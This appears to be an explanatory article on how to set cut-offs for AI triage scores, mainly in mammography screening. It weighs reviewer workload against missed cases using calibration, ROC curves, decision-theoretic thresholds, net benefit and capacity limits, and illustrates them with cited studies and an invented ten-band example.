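# Choosing AI score thresholds that trade human workload against missed cases

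## How a score cut-off decides which cases people see

AI triage uses a computer-generated score to decide how much human attention each case gets. A hospital may score X-rays before a radiologist opens them, and a law firm may score documents before a lawyer reads them. A higher score means that the case looks more like the ones the organisation wants to find, such as cancers or relevant documents. Reviewers have limited time, so someone has to choose the cut-off, or threshold, which is the score at which the handling changes.

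A higher cut-off reduces the workload, which is the number of reviews (a review is one person's examination of one case). It also leaves more true cases among those that people examine less closely or not at all. Some of these become missed cases, which are true cases that the AI and people together fail to find. Most of the measured evidence on this trade-off comes from breast screening, where programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) report that about 99.4% of screening examinations have a negative outcome.

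### Why a score is not automatically a probability

Reviewers work through the day's cases from the highest score down to the cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes how many cases they review but not how the cases are ranked. For this purpose, it is enough that true cases tend to score higher than the rest. The score does not have to be a probability, and often it is not one.

Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 are easy to mistake for percentage chances of cancer. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system with such a scale on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The median score was 7. If scores were percentages, at least half the women would have had a 7% chance of cancer or more, which implies at least 35 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists at the screening found about 5 per 1,000. Another system,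 Lunit INSIGHT MMG, also scores from 0 to 100 and has a cut-off of 10, but a score of 10 does not mean a 10% chance of cancer. According to *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, that cut-off corresponds to about 90% sensitivity in the system's internal tuning data, meaning that about nine in ten of the cancers there scored high enough to count as positive.

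Statisticians distinguish between a score's discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score separates true cases from the others. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten cases with a predicted risk of 10% turns out positive. Developers report discrimination more often, although *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that miscalibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

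A score can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one overestimated the risk in part of its range and another underestimated it. Ranking is enough for a rule such as "examine the top tenth", but a rule such as "examine everyone above a 5% risk" also needs calibration, and could send quite different numbers of patients for examination depending on the model.

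### How deciles work

Many systems show users a band from 1 to 10 in place of the raw score. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how to make such bands. COMPAS is software that American criminal justice agencies use to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a reference population, the "norm group", from lowest to highest and cut the ranking into ten equal-sized groups, called deciles. A new person gets the number of the decile their raw score falls into. Decile 8 therefore means a score above roughly 70% of the norm group and below the top 20%.

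So a decile shows how unusual a case is compared with the norm group, but not how likely it is to be positive. The guide notes that if the norm group consisted of highly violent offenders, a low decile would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. Ties cause a smaller problem. On the scale for past non-compliance, 30% of the norm group had a raw score of zero, enough to fill three deciles, and Northpointe's convention puts them all in decile 1.

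Transpara, a mammography system used in several of the largest screening studies, scores examinations from 1 to 10. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) explains that the developer calibrated the score on normal mammograms only, so that each band holds about a tenth of the normal examinations. Because almost everyone in ordinary screening is healthy, each band then also holds about a tenth of all women screened. The study's own sample had a much higher share of cancers, 653 among some 2,650 examinations, and these were concentrated in the upper bands, with 72.5% in band 10. Leaving out bands 1 to 5 removed 47% of the examinations rather than half. The tenths are approximate even in real screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early analysis of the Swedish MASAI trial by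 Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 7.2% of women were in the top band.

The risk within a band can also differ between patient groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers a system with three bands. In its "elevated" band, radiologists found 136 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the reference group, but only 48.5 per 1,000 among women with earlier breast surgery. The second rate is based on few cancers (95% confidence interval 24.8 to 92.7), so the size of the gap is uncertain. A site can at least set its cut-off using its own patients' scores. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, the model gave raw scores with no fixed scale, and researchers used 114,229 past local mammograms to find the cut-off for the highest-scoring tenth.

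### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An organisation has 100,000 cases, of which 600 are positive, and an AI system sorts them into ten bands of 10,000. From the lowest band to the highest, the bands hold 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 15, 25, 60 and 480 positives. Without AI, one person reviews each case. With AI, nobody reviews the cases below the cut-off.

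| Cut-off placed after band | Reviews saved | Positives left unreviewed | Share of positives above the cut-off | Share of negatives below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 13 | 97.8% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 60,000 | 20 | 96.7% | 60.3% |
| 7 | 70,000 | 35 | 94.2% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 80,000 | 60 | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| 9 | 90,000 | 120 | 80.0% | 90.4% |

Each step down the table saves another 10,000 reviews, but the number of additional positives left unreviewed varies. Going from band 5 to band 6 leaves 7 more unreviewed, while going from band 8 to band 9 leaves 60 more. Choosing a row requires a judgement that the table can't provide, about how much reviewer time it is worth spending to avoid missing a case. Decision theory expresses this judgement as a formula.

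Reviewers also miss some positives, so not every unreviewed positive is an extra missed case. Suppose they find nine in ten of the positives they see. If they review everything, they find 540 of the 600. With the cut-off after band 7, they see 565 and find about 508. The cut-off therefore adds about 32 missed cases rather than 35, since reviewers would have overlooked three or four of the 35 anyway. This assumes that they read the remaining cases exactly as before. They may not, because a higher proportion of positives can change how people read.

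### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

The standard names for the last two columns of the table are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases found, which for the cut-off alone means the share that fall above it. Specificity is the share of negative cases that fall below the cut-off. Together, the two values are called the operating point. With the cut-off after band 7, the invented system has a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 70.4%.

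Each cut-off has its own operating point, and the line through all of these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole ranking, but an organisation with one cut-off works at a single point, so a high AUC does not guarantee that the chosen point is a good one.

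Changing the cut-off changes the sensitivity and specificity of the same software. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports results for 318 breasts with cancer. At the developer's recommended cut-off of 10, the AI flagged 282 of them, a sensitivity of 88.7%. At 4.5, where its specificity matched that of human readers, it flagged 293, or 92.1%. Researchers therefore have to set products to a common sensitivity or specificity before comparing them. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* does this in two ways, by matching the sensitivity of radiologists and by fixing specificity at 90%.

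The same cut-off can also give different operating points when the cases differ. Blum and colleagues applied a cut-off of 23 to images from three makes of mammography machine. It flagged 23.5% of the examinations from the Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. Sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens images and 65.7% on the Philips images.

Prevalence, the share of true cases among all cases, also affects how many cases reviewers get and how many positives go unread. It is 0.6% in the invented example. With the cut-off after band 9, reviewers get 10,000 cases, of which 4.8% are positive, and 120 positives stay below the cut-off. At a second site of the same size, with the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 6%, reviewers get about 13,800 cases, of which 35% are positive, and 1,200 positives stay below. Both sites are at the same point on the ROC curve,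 so the curve doesn't show these differences in workload and missed cases.

### What the cut-off can control

So far, a low score has meant that nobody looks at the case, but screening programmes have other options. The European standard is double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same mammogram. In Norway, if either of them suspects something, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for further tests. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, a small gain given that it doubles the number of readings.

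Interval cancers are those found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. They are the closest thing screening has to a count of missed cases. Among the 122,969 Norwegian examinations that Larsen and colleagues studied, double reading led to 752 cancers found at screening, and 205 interval cancers followed. Not all of the 205 were reading errors, since a tumour may grow between screens or fail to show on a mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images for 46 interval cancers. They judged 41% to have been true negatives and 17% clear false negatives; the others had shown minimal signs.

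With **no human review**, a case that scores below the cut-off is reported as normal on the AI's score alone. This saves the most work, but a positive case below the cut-off is missed unless symptoms or a later test reveal it. Researchers have studied this option for chest X-rays as well as mammograms. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that AI sorted 54.8% of a sample of more than half a million X-rays on its own. The law may prohibit this option. In the United Kingdom, a human must be the final signatory of an imaging report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

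**One reviewer instead of two.** Here a low score costs the case its second reading but not its first. Larsen and colleagues worked out, from the radiologists' past decisions, what the same cut-off would have done under each arrangement:

| Cut-off after score | Readers for low scores | Readings saved | Of 752 screen-detected cancers, no longer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 50% | 17 |
| 5 | one | 25% | 5 |
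| 7 | none | 70% | 33 |
| 7 | one | 35% | 6 |

A cut-off after 7 misses 33 cancers if no radiologist reads the mammograms scored 7 or lower, and 6 if one radiologist does. Keeping that one reader halves the workload saved. These radiologists had not seen any AI scores, though. They might read a mammogram differently if they knew that it had scored low and that no colleague would check it.

Official advice on this arrangement is divided. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest giving AI support to both readers, but not replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. The evidence for both suggestions is rated as very low certainty. Ten Italian scientific societies want AI to decide which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast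 AI*.

A cut-off can also add work. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score could send a mammogram to the consensus meeting in addition to its two ordinary readings. Only the AI picked out a cancer in one 69-year-old woman, and tissue examination confirmed that it was invasive. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a French variant in which AI acts as a safety net for mammograms that radiologists have already classed as normal or benign. Women who score below this kind of cut-off lose nothing, because they have had the usual readings. If the cut-off is too high, the programme misses some of the extra cancers AI could find, but if it is too low, the consensus meeting fills up with mammograms from healthy women, some of whom may be recalled unnecessarily.

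## Decision theory: a cut-off as a price put on missed cases

The ten-band table does not show how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one missed case. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, converts an answer into a cut-off. The method is to assign a cost to each outcome, calculate the average cost of reviewing a case and of leaving it unreviewed, and choose the option with the lower average.

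### Deriving the cut-off

Let c be the cost of one review, L the loss from a missed case, d the probability that a reviewer recognises a true case on seeing it, and p the probability that a given case is positive.

- If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is pL.
- If someone reviews it, the organisation pays c and still misses a true case with probability p(1 − d), so the expected loss is c + p(1 − d)L.

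Review is therefore the cheaper choice when pdL is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c / (dL).

The right-hand side is the cut-off probability. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be in any unit, and the simplest is one review. With c = 1, dL is the largest number of reviews worth doing for each true case among them.

L covers only the harm that finding the case would have prevented. If a tumour would be just as curable two years later, L is small, however serious the disease. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* likewise notes that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. The review cost c includes the reader's time and, when nearly all cases are negative, can also include the average cost per review of the false alarms that reviewers raise.

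In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give a more general formula with a separate cost for each of the four possible outcomes. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the cost, measured as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of detecting a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Entering the costs of review into the same formula gives c/(dL).

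### The same rule on the ROC curve

Developers often publish ROC curves without probabilities, so it helps to state the rule in terms of the ROC curve too. Let π be the prevalence. Lowering the cut-off slightly sends reviewers some extra negatives and some extra positives. Each extra negative costs c, and each extra positive gains dL − c, the value of the review less its cost.

Suppose the false positive rate rises by a small amount x. If the slope of the curve at that point is s, sensitivity rises by sx. As shares of all cases, the extra negatives are (1 − π)x and the extra positives are πsx. Costs and gains balance when (1 − π)xc = πsx(dL − c), which gives

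s = (1 − π)c / (π(dL − c)).

Lowering the cut-off is worth the extra reviews where the curve is steeper than this slope, but the cut-off is already too low where the curve is flatter.

### Which of the ten bands deserve review

With c = 1 and dL = 500, the cut-off probability is 1/500, or 0.2%, so a band of 10,000 cases is worth reviewing if it contains more than 20 positives.

| Band | Positives | Reviews per positive | Value of reviewing the band, less its cost |
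|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 to 5 | 2,000 to 10,000 | −9,500 to −7,500 |
| 6 | 7 | 1,429 | −6,500 |
| 7 | 15 | 667 | −2,500 |
| 8 | 25 | 400 | +2,500 |
| 9 | 60 | 167 | +20,000 |
| 10 | 480 | 21 | +230,000 |

People should review bands 8, 9 and 10, which puts the cut-off between bands 7 and 8. The slope formula gives the same answer. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the required slope is 0.33, which falls between the ROC curve's slopes of 0.42 across band 8 and 0.25 across band 7.

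The second site in the earlier example had the same ROC curve but a prevalence of 6%. At the same costs, the required slope is only 0.03, so every score range except the lowest is worth reviewing. The cut-off probability is still 0.2%, but cases at this site reach it at much lower scores.

### When a review adds less

If reviewers find nine in ten of the true cases they see, as in the earlier example, a dL of 500 means that L is about 556. If hurried reviewers find only seven in ten, dL falls to 389 and the cut-off probability rises to 0.26%, so band 8, at 0.25%, falls just below it. Less accurate reviewers get fewer cases because each of their reviews prevents less harm but takes as much work as before. Detection may also differ between bands. A tumour faint enough to get a low AI score may also be hard for a radiologist to see, which would weaken the argument for reading the bottom bands.

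The value of a second review depends on how many true cases it finds that the first reviewer missed. Suppose the second reviewer finds half of those cases, raising detection from 90% to 95%. Then d is 0.05, and the cut-off probability for a second review is 3.6%. Only band 10, at 4.8%, is above the cut-off. If the second reviewer raises detection by only two percentage points, the cut-off is 9% and no band reaches it.

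A second opinion has no value if it can't change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that would put the probability of disease at 98% if the result were abnormal and 76% if it were normal. Many physicians would not consider the test worthwhile because they would make the same decision either way.

### Two cut-offs: clear, review or act at once

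Software could also act on the highest scores without waiting for a person, for instance by recalling a woman for further tests. This would require a second, upper cut-off. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimal rule for a system that can decline to classify a case, an ability engineers call the reject option.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, set out the version for two classes. Any error costs 1 and handing a case over costs c, which must be less than 0.5. The rule is:

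- clear the case if its probability of being positive is below c;
- hand it over if the probability is between c and 1 − c;
- treat it as positive if the probability is above 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, cases scored between 20% and 80% go to people. As c rises, the two cut-offs move closer together, and at 0.5 they meet, so no case is worth handing over.

The rule is symmetrical because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed case costs L, a false alarm costs F, and reviewers are always right. Acting without a review has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, while a review costs c, so acting is cheaper when p is above 1 − c/F. The lower cut-off is c/L. If a missed case costs as much as 500 reviews and an unnecessary recall as much as 20, people should review every case with p between 0.2% and 95%. Even the top band in the invented example averages only 4.8%,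 so recalling everyone in it automatically would cost far more than reviewing them.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived a similar pair of cut-offs for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. Their cut-offs depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment, so if human review takes the place of the test, they allow for reviewer error. The simple form of Chow's rule has no term for reviewer error, but it remains a starting point for research on classifiers that can abstain, including *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

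### Net benefit

Most people cannot put a number on the harm of a missed cancer, but many can say how many biopsies they would do to find one. Vickers and Elkin built on this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) by starting from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, which indicates how the patient weighs missed disease against unnecessary treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

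The chosen probability, t, therefore fixes the exchange rate between errors. The formula for net benefit uses this rate to express false positives in units of true positives:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases.

In triage, t is c/(dL), so t/(1 − t) equals c/(dL − c), the same cost ratio as in the slope formula. With c = 1 and dL = 500, reviewing 499 negative cases cancels out the net benefit of reviewing one positive case.

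Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an invented study of 100 men with raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. The other 50 positive results come from the 75 men without it, so using the marker would spare the remaining 25 a biopsy but miss three high-grade cancers.

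A urologist willing to do up to 10 biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%. That means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the exchange rate is 1/9. Per 100 men, the net benefit is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for a biopsy in everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 with the marker, so the urologist should ignore the marker. At a threshold of 20%, the exchange rate is 1/4 and the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.25.

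A decision curve plots this calculation over a range of thresholds. To set the range, Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. The urologist could see other doctors doing a biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%, but rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. At the other end, the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. The method can also include the burden of the test itself. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer with a perfect scanner, the analyst subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit.

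This kind of analysis suits AI that removes mammograms from radiologists' worklists. In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, propose judging such systems by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. They note that many published studies report sensitivity and specificity instead. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the essentials for any report on a medical prediction model.

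### The hidden cost ratio in Youden's index

Many researchers avoid stating costs by choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This choice still implies a value for c/(dL), although the index looks neutral because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. The index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and setting s = 1 in the slope formula gives c/(dL) = π. Using the index therefore amounts to choosing the prevalence as the cut-off probability.

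In the invented example, the prevalence is 0.6%, which is also the share of positives in band 9, so the index is the same whether the cut-off comes before or after that band. Either choice leaves band 8 unread and implies that a true case is worth 167 reviews. At the site with 6% prevalence, the index gives the same cut-offs, but there they imply that a true case is worth only 17 reviews.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows the same effect with invented tests on 120 people. At a prevalence of 25%, one misclassified patient counts as much in the index as three misclassified healthy people. At 75%, the ratio is reversed. The two errors count equally only when half the population has the disease. Smits notes that the heavy weight on missed cases may still be reasonable when a disease is rare and a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor.

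Colli, Fraquelli and colleagues (2016) measured how much the choice matters in *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*. They had liver stiffness readings and biopsies from 728 patients, and asked ten Italian liver units to compare the benefit of treating someone with significant scarring with the harm of treating someone without it. For the newer drugs, the units judged the benefit to be 8.3 times the harm on average. Colli and colleagues entered this ratio into the slope formula and applied the resulting cut-off to an imaginary group of 1,000 patients. The last column below adds the two kinds of error, counting each missed patient as 8.3 unnecessary treatments.

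| Stiffness cut-off (kPa) | Basis | Missed patients | Unnecessary treatments | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Benefit and harm | 6 | 413 | 463 |
| 7.65 | Existing practice | 73 | 167 | 773 |
| 9.3 | Youden's index | 138 | 81 | 1,226 |

Weighted by the doctors' own values, the errors from the Youden cut-off add up to more than twice those from the cut-off based on benefit and harm. Yet treating all 1,000 patients would miss nobody and give 468 unnecessary treatments, for a weighted total of 468. For drugs this safe and effective, the stiffness test hardly improves on treating everyone.

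The lower cut-off reduces missed cases and increases false alarms, because lowering a cut-off can only move patients from the negative group to the positive one. If both error rates fall in a comparison between net benefit and Youden's index, something besides the cut-off must have changed, such as the model or the test cases.

Even so, the index remains popular. In 2025, *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* reported net benefit but still used Youden's index to set the cut-off, "as is usual". A weighted version, given in *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker*, avoids the problem. It multiplies specificity by the slope derived above, which combines the costs with the prevalence.

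### Objections and replies

Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that reliable figures for the costs are rare and may not hold in another place or at another time. Specialists also disagree widely. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* reports that clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX. A doctor who uses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, while one who uses 40% accepts 1.5.

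But an approximate ratio is often enough. In the ten-band example, any dL between 400 and 667 gives the same cut-off, and at a dL of 500, moving the cut-off by one band in either direction loses only 1% of the total value. The ten liver units gave ratios from 4 to 17 for significant scarring, and 4.5 kPa has the lowest weighted total of the three cut-offs at every ratio in that range.

Some decisions are more sensitive to the ratio. *Label leakage unmasked* reports on a model that screens for autism. When a missed case counted twice as much as a false alarm, the cut-off that minimized weighted errors found 73% of true cases. When it counted five times as much, the best cut-off found 99.8%. The cut-off did not change between ratios of 10 and 20. An institution can check how much the ratio matters on its own data before trying to make it more exact. Any cut-off implies a ratio, even if the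 institution never states one.

**The scores may be miscalibrated.** The formula gives the cut-off as a probability, so it needs calibrated scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* tested ADNEX on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than the model predicted. If a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the cut-off should be 10%. In these data, a cut-off of 6% gave the least total harm with that weighting, as one would expect if a predicted 6% understated the true risk. Miscalibration near the cut-off can even make using a model worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

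One remedy, if an institution has enough past cases with known outcomes, is to calculate the total cost of using each possible score as the cut-off and choose the lowest, without relying on the predicted probabilities. The result then depends on the prevalence in those cases, and in a small sample it may be heavily influenced by chance. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability isn't necessary, because the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. A model can be badly calibrated at 60% and still work well with a cut-off of 0.2%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes.

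**The losses fall on different people.** A hospital pays for the review, one patient has the missed cancer, and another has the unnecessary biopsy. Adding these losses together assumes that a gain to one can make up for a loss to another. The figures also depend on who supplies them. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' judgements tend to differ from those of patients, and consider the patients' views more important. They add that where waiting lists are long, a false alarm also delays care for someone else.

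Vickers and colleagues reply that a wide enough range of thresholds covers the differences between patients, so researchers don't need to ask each patient. This works for a biopsy, which a patient can refuse after hearing the risk. It works less well for triage, where one cut-off applies to everyone and people who score below it may not know that nobody looked at their images.

The hepatitis figures illustrate the difficulty, because Colli and colleagues asked only doctors and told them to leave money out of "harm", even though the drugs were rationed because of their high price. A health service that counted the cost of 413 unnecessary treatments would set a higher cut-off, and more patients with scarred livers would go untreated.

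## Workload targets and sensitivity targets compared

The formula c/(dL) needs a figure for the loss from a missed case, and many institutions have none they would be willing to defend. They can instead set a workload target or a sensitivity target, which are easier to state. A workload target fixes how many cases people review and lets sensitivity vary. For example, a hospital with a given number of radiologists may decide that they will read 30% of cases. A sensitivity target fixes the share of true cases to find and lets the workload vary. A law firm may want to find 95% of the relevant documents, however many its lawyers have to read.

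### The two rules step by step

A workload target needs only scores:

1. Score the cases and rank them from highest to lowest.
2. Take the chosen share, or the chosen number, from the top.
3. Use the lowest score taken as the cut-off.

A sensitivity target needs past cases that the institution knows to be positive:

1. Score the known positives and rank them from lowest to highest.
2. Work out how many of them may fall below the cut-off. With 600 positives and a target of 95%, the answer is 30.
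3. Use the highest cut-off that leaves no more than this number below it.

Choosing the highest cut-off that meets the sensitivity target minimizes the workload. Statisticians call this approach Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the more serious kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible.

In the ten-band example, the top 30% of cases contain 565 of the 600 positives, or 94.2%. A 95% sensitivity target requires 570, so the cut-off has to move down to the bottom of band 7. People then review 40% of cases, and sensitivity rises to 96.7%.

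Much of this extra work comes from using whole bands, since five of the 15 positives in band 7 would be enough. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) shows how to reach a point between two cut-offs by random selection. Reviewing a random third of band 7 would bring the total to about 33,300 reviews, with an average sensitivity of 95%. An institution that has the raw scores could instead review the top third of the band, which would be easier to explain to a patient than random selection.

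Anyone setting a sensitivity target also has to specify whether it applies to the cut-off alone or to the whole process. If reviewers recognise only nine in ten of the positives they see, no cut-off can bring the whole process up to 95% sensitivity.

Provost and Fawcett express a workload target as a line on the ROC graph. If staff can handle K cases, then

(positives × sensitivity) + (negatives × false positive rate) ≤ K.

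The best operating point is where the ROC curve meets this line. In the invented example, with 600 positives and 99,400 negatives, the line is almost vertical because nearly all the reviews go to negatives. When true cases are this rare, limiting the workload is almost the same as limiting the false positive rate. A sensitivity target is a horizontal line. Neither target accounts for the slope of the curve, which the cost-based rule uses, so either can produce a cut-off that the costs don't justify.

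### What happens when conditions change

An institution can apply a workload target in two ways. The software can rank each new batch of cases and send the top 30% to reviewers, whatever their scores. Or the institution can find the score that 30% of past cases reached and use it as a fixed cut-off. Both methods select the same cases at first, but their selections differ if the distribution of scores changes.

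The table applies three changes to the ten-band example. The percentages are the share of positives above the cut-off.

| Situation | Top 30%, ranked afresh | Fixed cut-off after band 7 | Cut-off after band 6, set for 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30,000 reviews, 94.2% | 30,000 reviews, 94.2% | 40,000 reviews, 96.7% |
| Prevalence doubles | 30,000 reviews, 94.0% | 30,400 reviews, 94.2% | 40,300 reviews, 96.7% |
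| New equipment lifts every case by one band | 30,000 reviews, 94.2% | 40,000 reviews, 96.7% | 50,000 reviews, 97.8% |
| Staff can do only 20,000 reviews | 20,000 reviews, 90.0% | 10,000 cases waiting | 20,000 cases waiting |

The second row doubles the prevalence and assumes that positives and negatives each score as they did before. The percentages hardly change, but the number of positives left unreviewed doubles, from 35 to about 70 under the workload targets and from 20 to 40 under the sensitivity target. The cost formula would add band 7 to human review, because about 0.3% of its cases are now positive and, at a dL of 500, the formula recommends review above a probability of 0.2%.

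If new equipment raises every score equally, ranking the cases afresh cancels out the rise. With a fixed cut-off, the workload jumps until someone corrects the cut-off. Correcting a cut-off set to a workload target takes only scores from the new equipment, but correcting one set to a sensitivity target takes confirmed positives from it.

If only half the cases come from the new machines, ranking afresh causes a different problem, because the new machines' higher scores push cases from the old machines out of the top 30%. In the ten-band example, reviewers would see 35% of cases from the new machines and 25% from the old. If positives are spread evenly within each band, sensitivity would be 95.4% on the new machines and 92.1% on the old. The total workload would not show this difference, so a hospital with mixed equipment needs to check each machine type separately. The differences can be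 large, as the Swiss mammography data showed.

**Absent staff.** When capacity falls, meeting a workload target means raising the cut-off and missing more cases. Under a sensitivity target, the same number of cases still go to review, and those beyond capacity wait. If reviewers take the 40,000 cases as they arrive and get through half of them, they see about 290 of the 580 positives on time, compared with 540 if they start with the highest scores. The same choice of order arises when AI drafts are waiting for a human check.

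Ranking afresh gives managers a predictable workload, but the software must wait for a batch to build up or compare each case with recent ones. Two patients with the same score may also be treated differently because one came on a busier day. Ranking can also hide a fault. If a software update made the scores meaningless, reviewers would still get their usual 30% of cases, whereas a fixed cut-off would probably produce an unusual number and prompt someone to investigate.

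A fixed cut-off treats cases with the same score alike, but the workload varies somewhat from day to day. If 1,000 cases arrive each day and an average of 30% score above the cut-off, chance alone would make the number above it vary between about 270 and 330 on most days.

A workload target can be a share of cases or a fixed number, and the choice matters when the caseload changes. If the ten-band organisation always reviews 30,000 cases and its caseload grows by a fifth, the share reviewed falls from 30% to 25%, and sensitivity falls to about 92%. Provost and Fawcett point out that a change in the number of cases can also change which model is best, because one model may be better at picking out the top few cases and another at ranking the rest.

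### The shadow price of a capacity limit

Suppose the costs justify 30,000 reviews but staff have time for only 20,000. Economists describe such a limit by its shadow price, which is the net gain from being able to do one more review. If λ is the shadow price, a case deserves review only when

p > (c + λ) / (dL).

A limit that prevents worthwhile reviews therefore has the same effect on the cut-off as raising the cost of a review from c to c + λ. If staff have time for every worthwhile review, λ is zero and the formula does not change.

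The next table uses the earlier figures, c = 1 and dL = 500.

| Reviews available | Next band in line | Benefit of one more review | Shadow price (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 0.75 | 0 |

Overtime would be worth paying for at up to three times the usual cost if staff can do 10,000 reviews, and at up to 1.25 times if they can do 20,000. If they can do 30,000, more staff would not help, because reviews in band 7 cost more than they are worth.

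The shadow price λ can also change while the workload stays the same. If prevalence doubles, the benefit of one more review after the first 30,000 rises from 0.75 to about 1.5, and λ rises from zero to about 0.5. If a hospital kept to its workload target, its staffing figures would not change, even though extra reviews had become worthwhile.

A sensitivity target affects the other side of the formula, the implied value of dL. Reviewing band 7 is worthwhile only if dL is at least 667. If an institution believes that dL is 500 but insists on 95% sensitivity and can only choose whole bands, it has to review band 7, and so acts as though a missed case were a third more harmful than it believes.

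*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines "realized net benefit" as the net benefit an institution can achieve with the resources it has. In one example with an absolute limit, an intensive care unit has only three free beds, so a patient above the cut-off can't benefit once the beds are full. The paper then allows the hospital to convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives carry a higher penalty, so a patient needs a higher risk to justify using a converted bed.

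### When matching the cut-off to capacity fails

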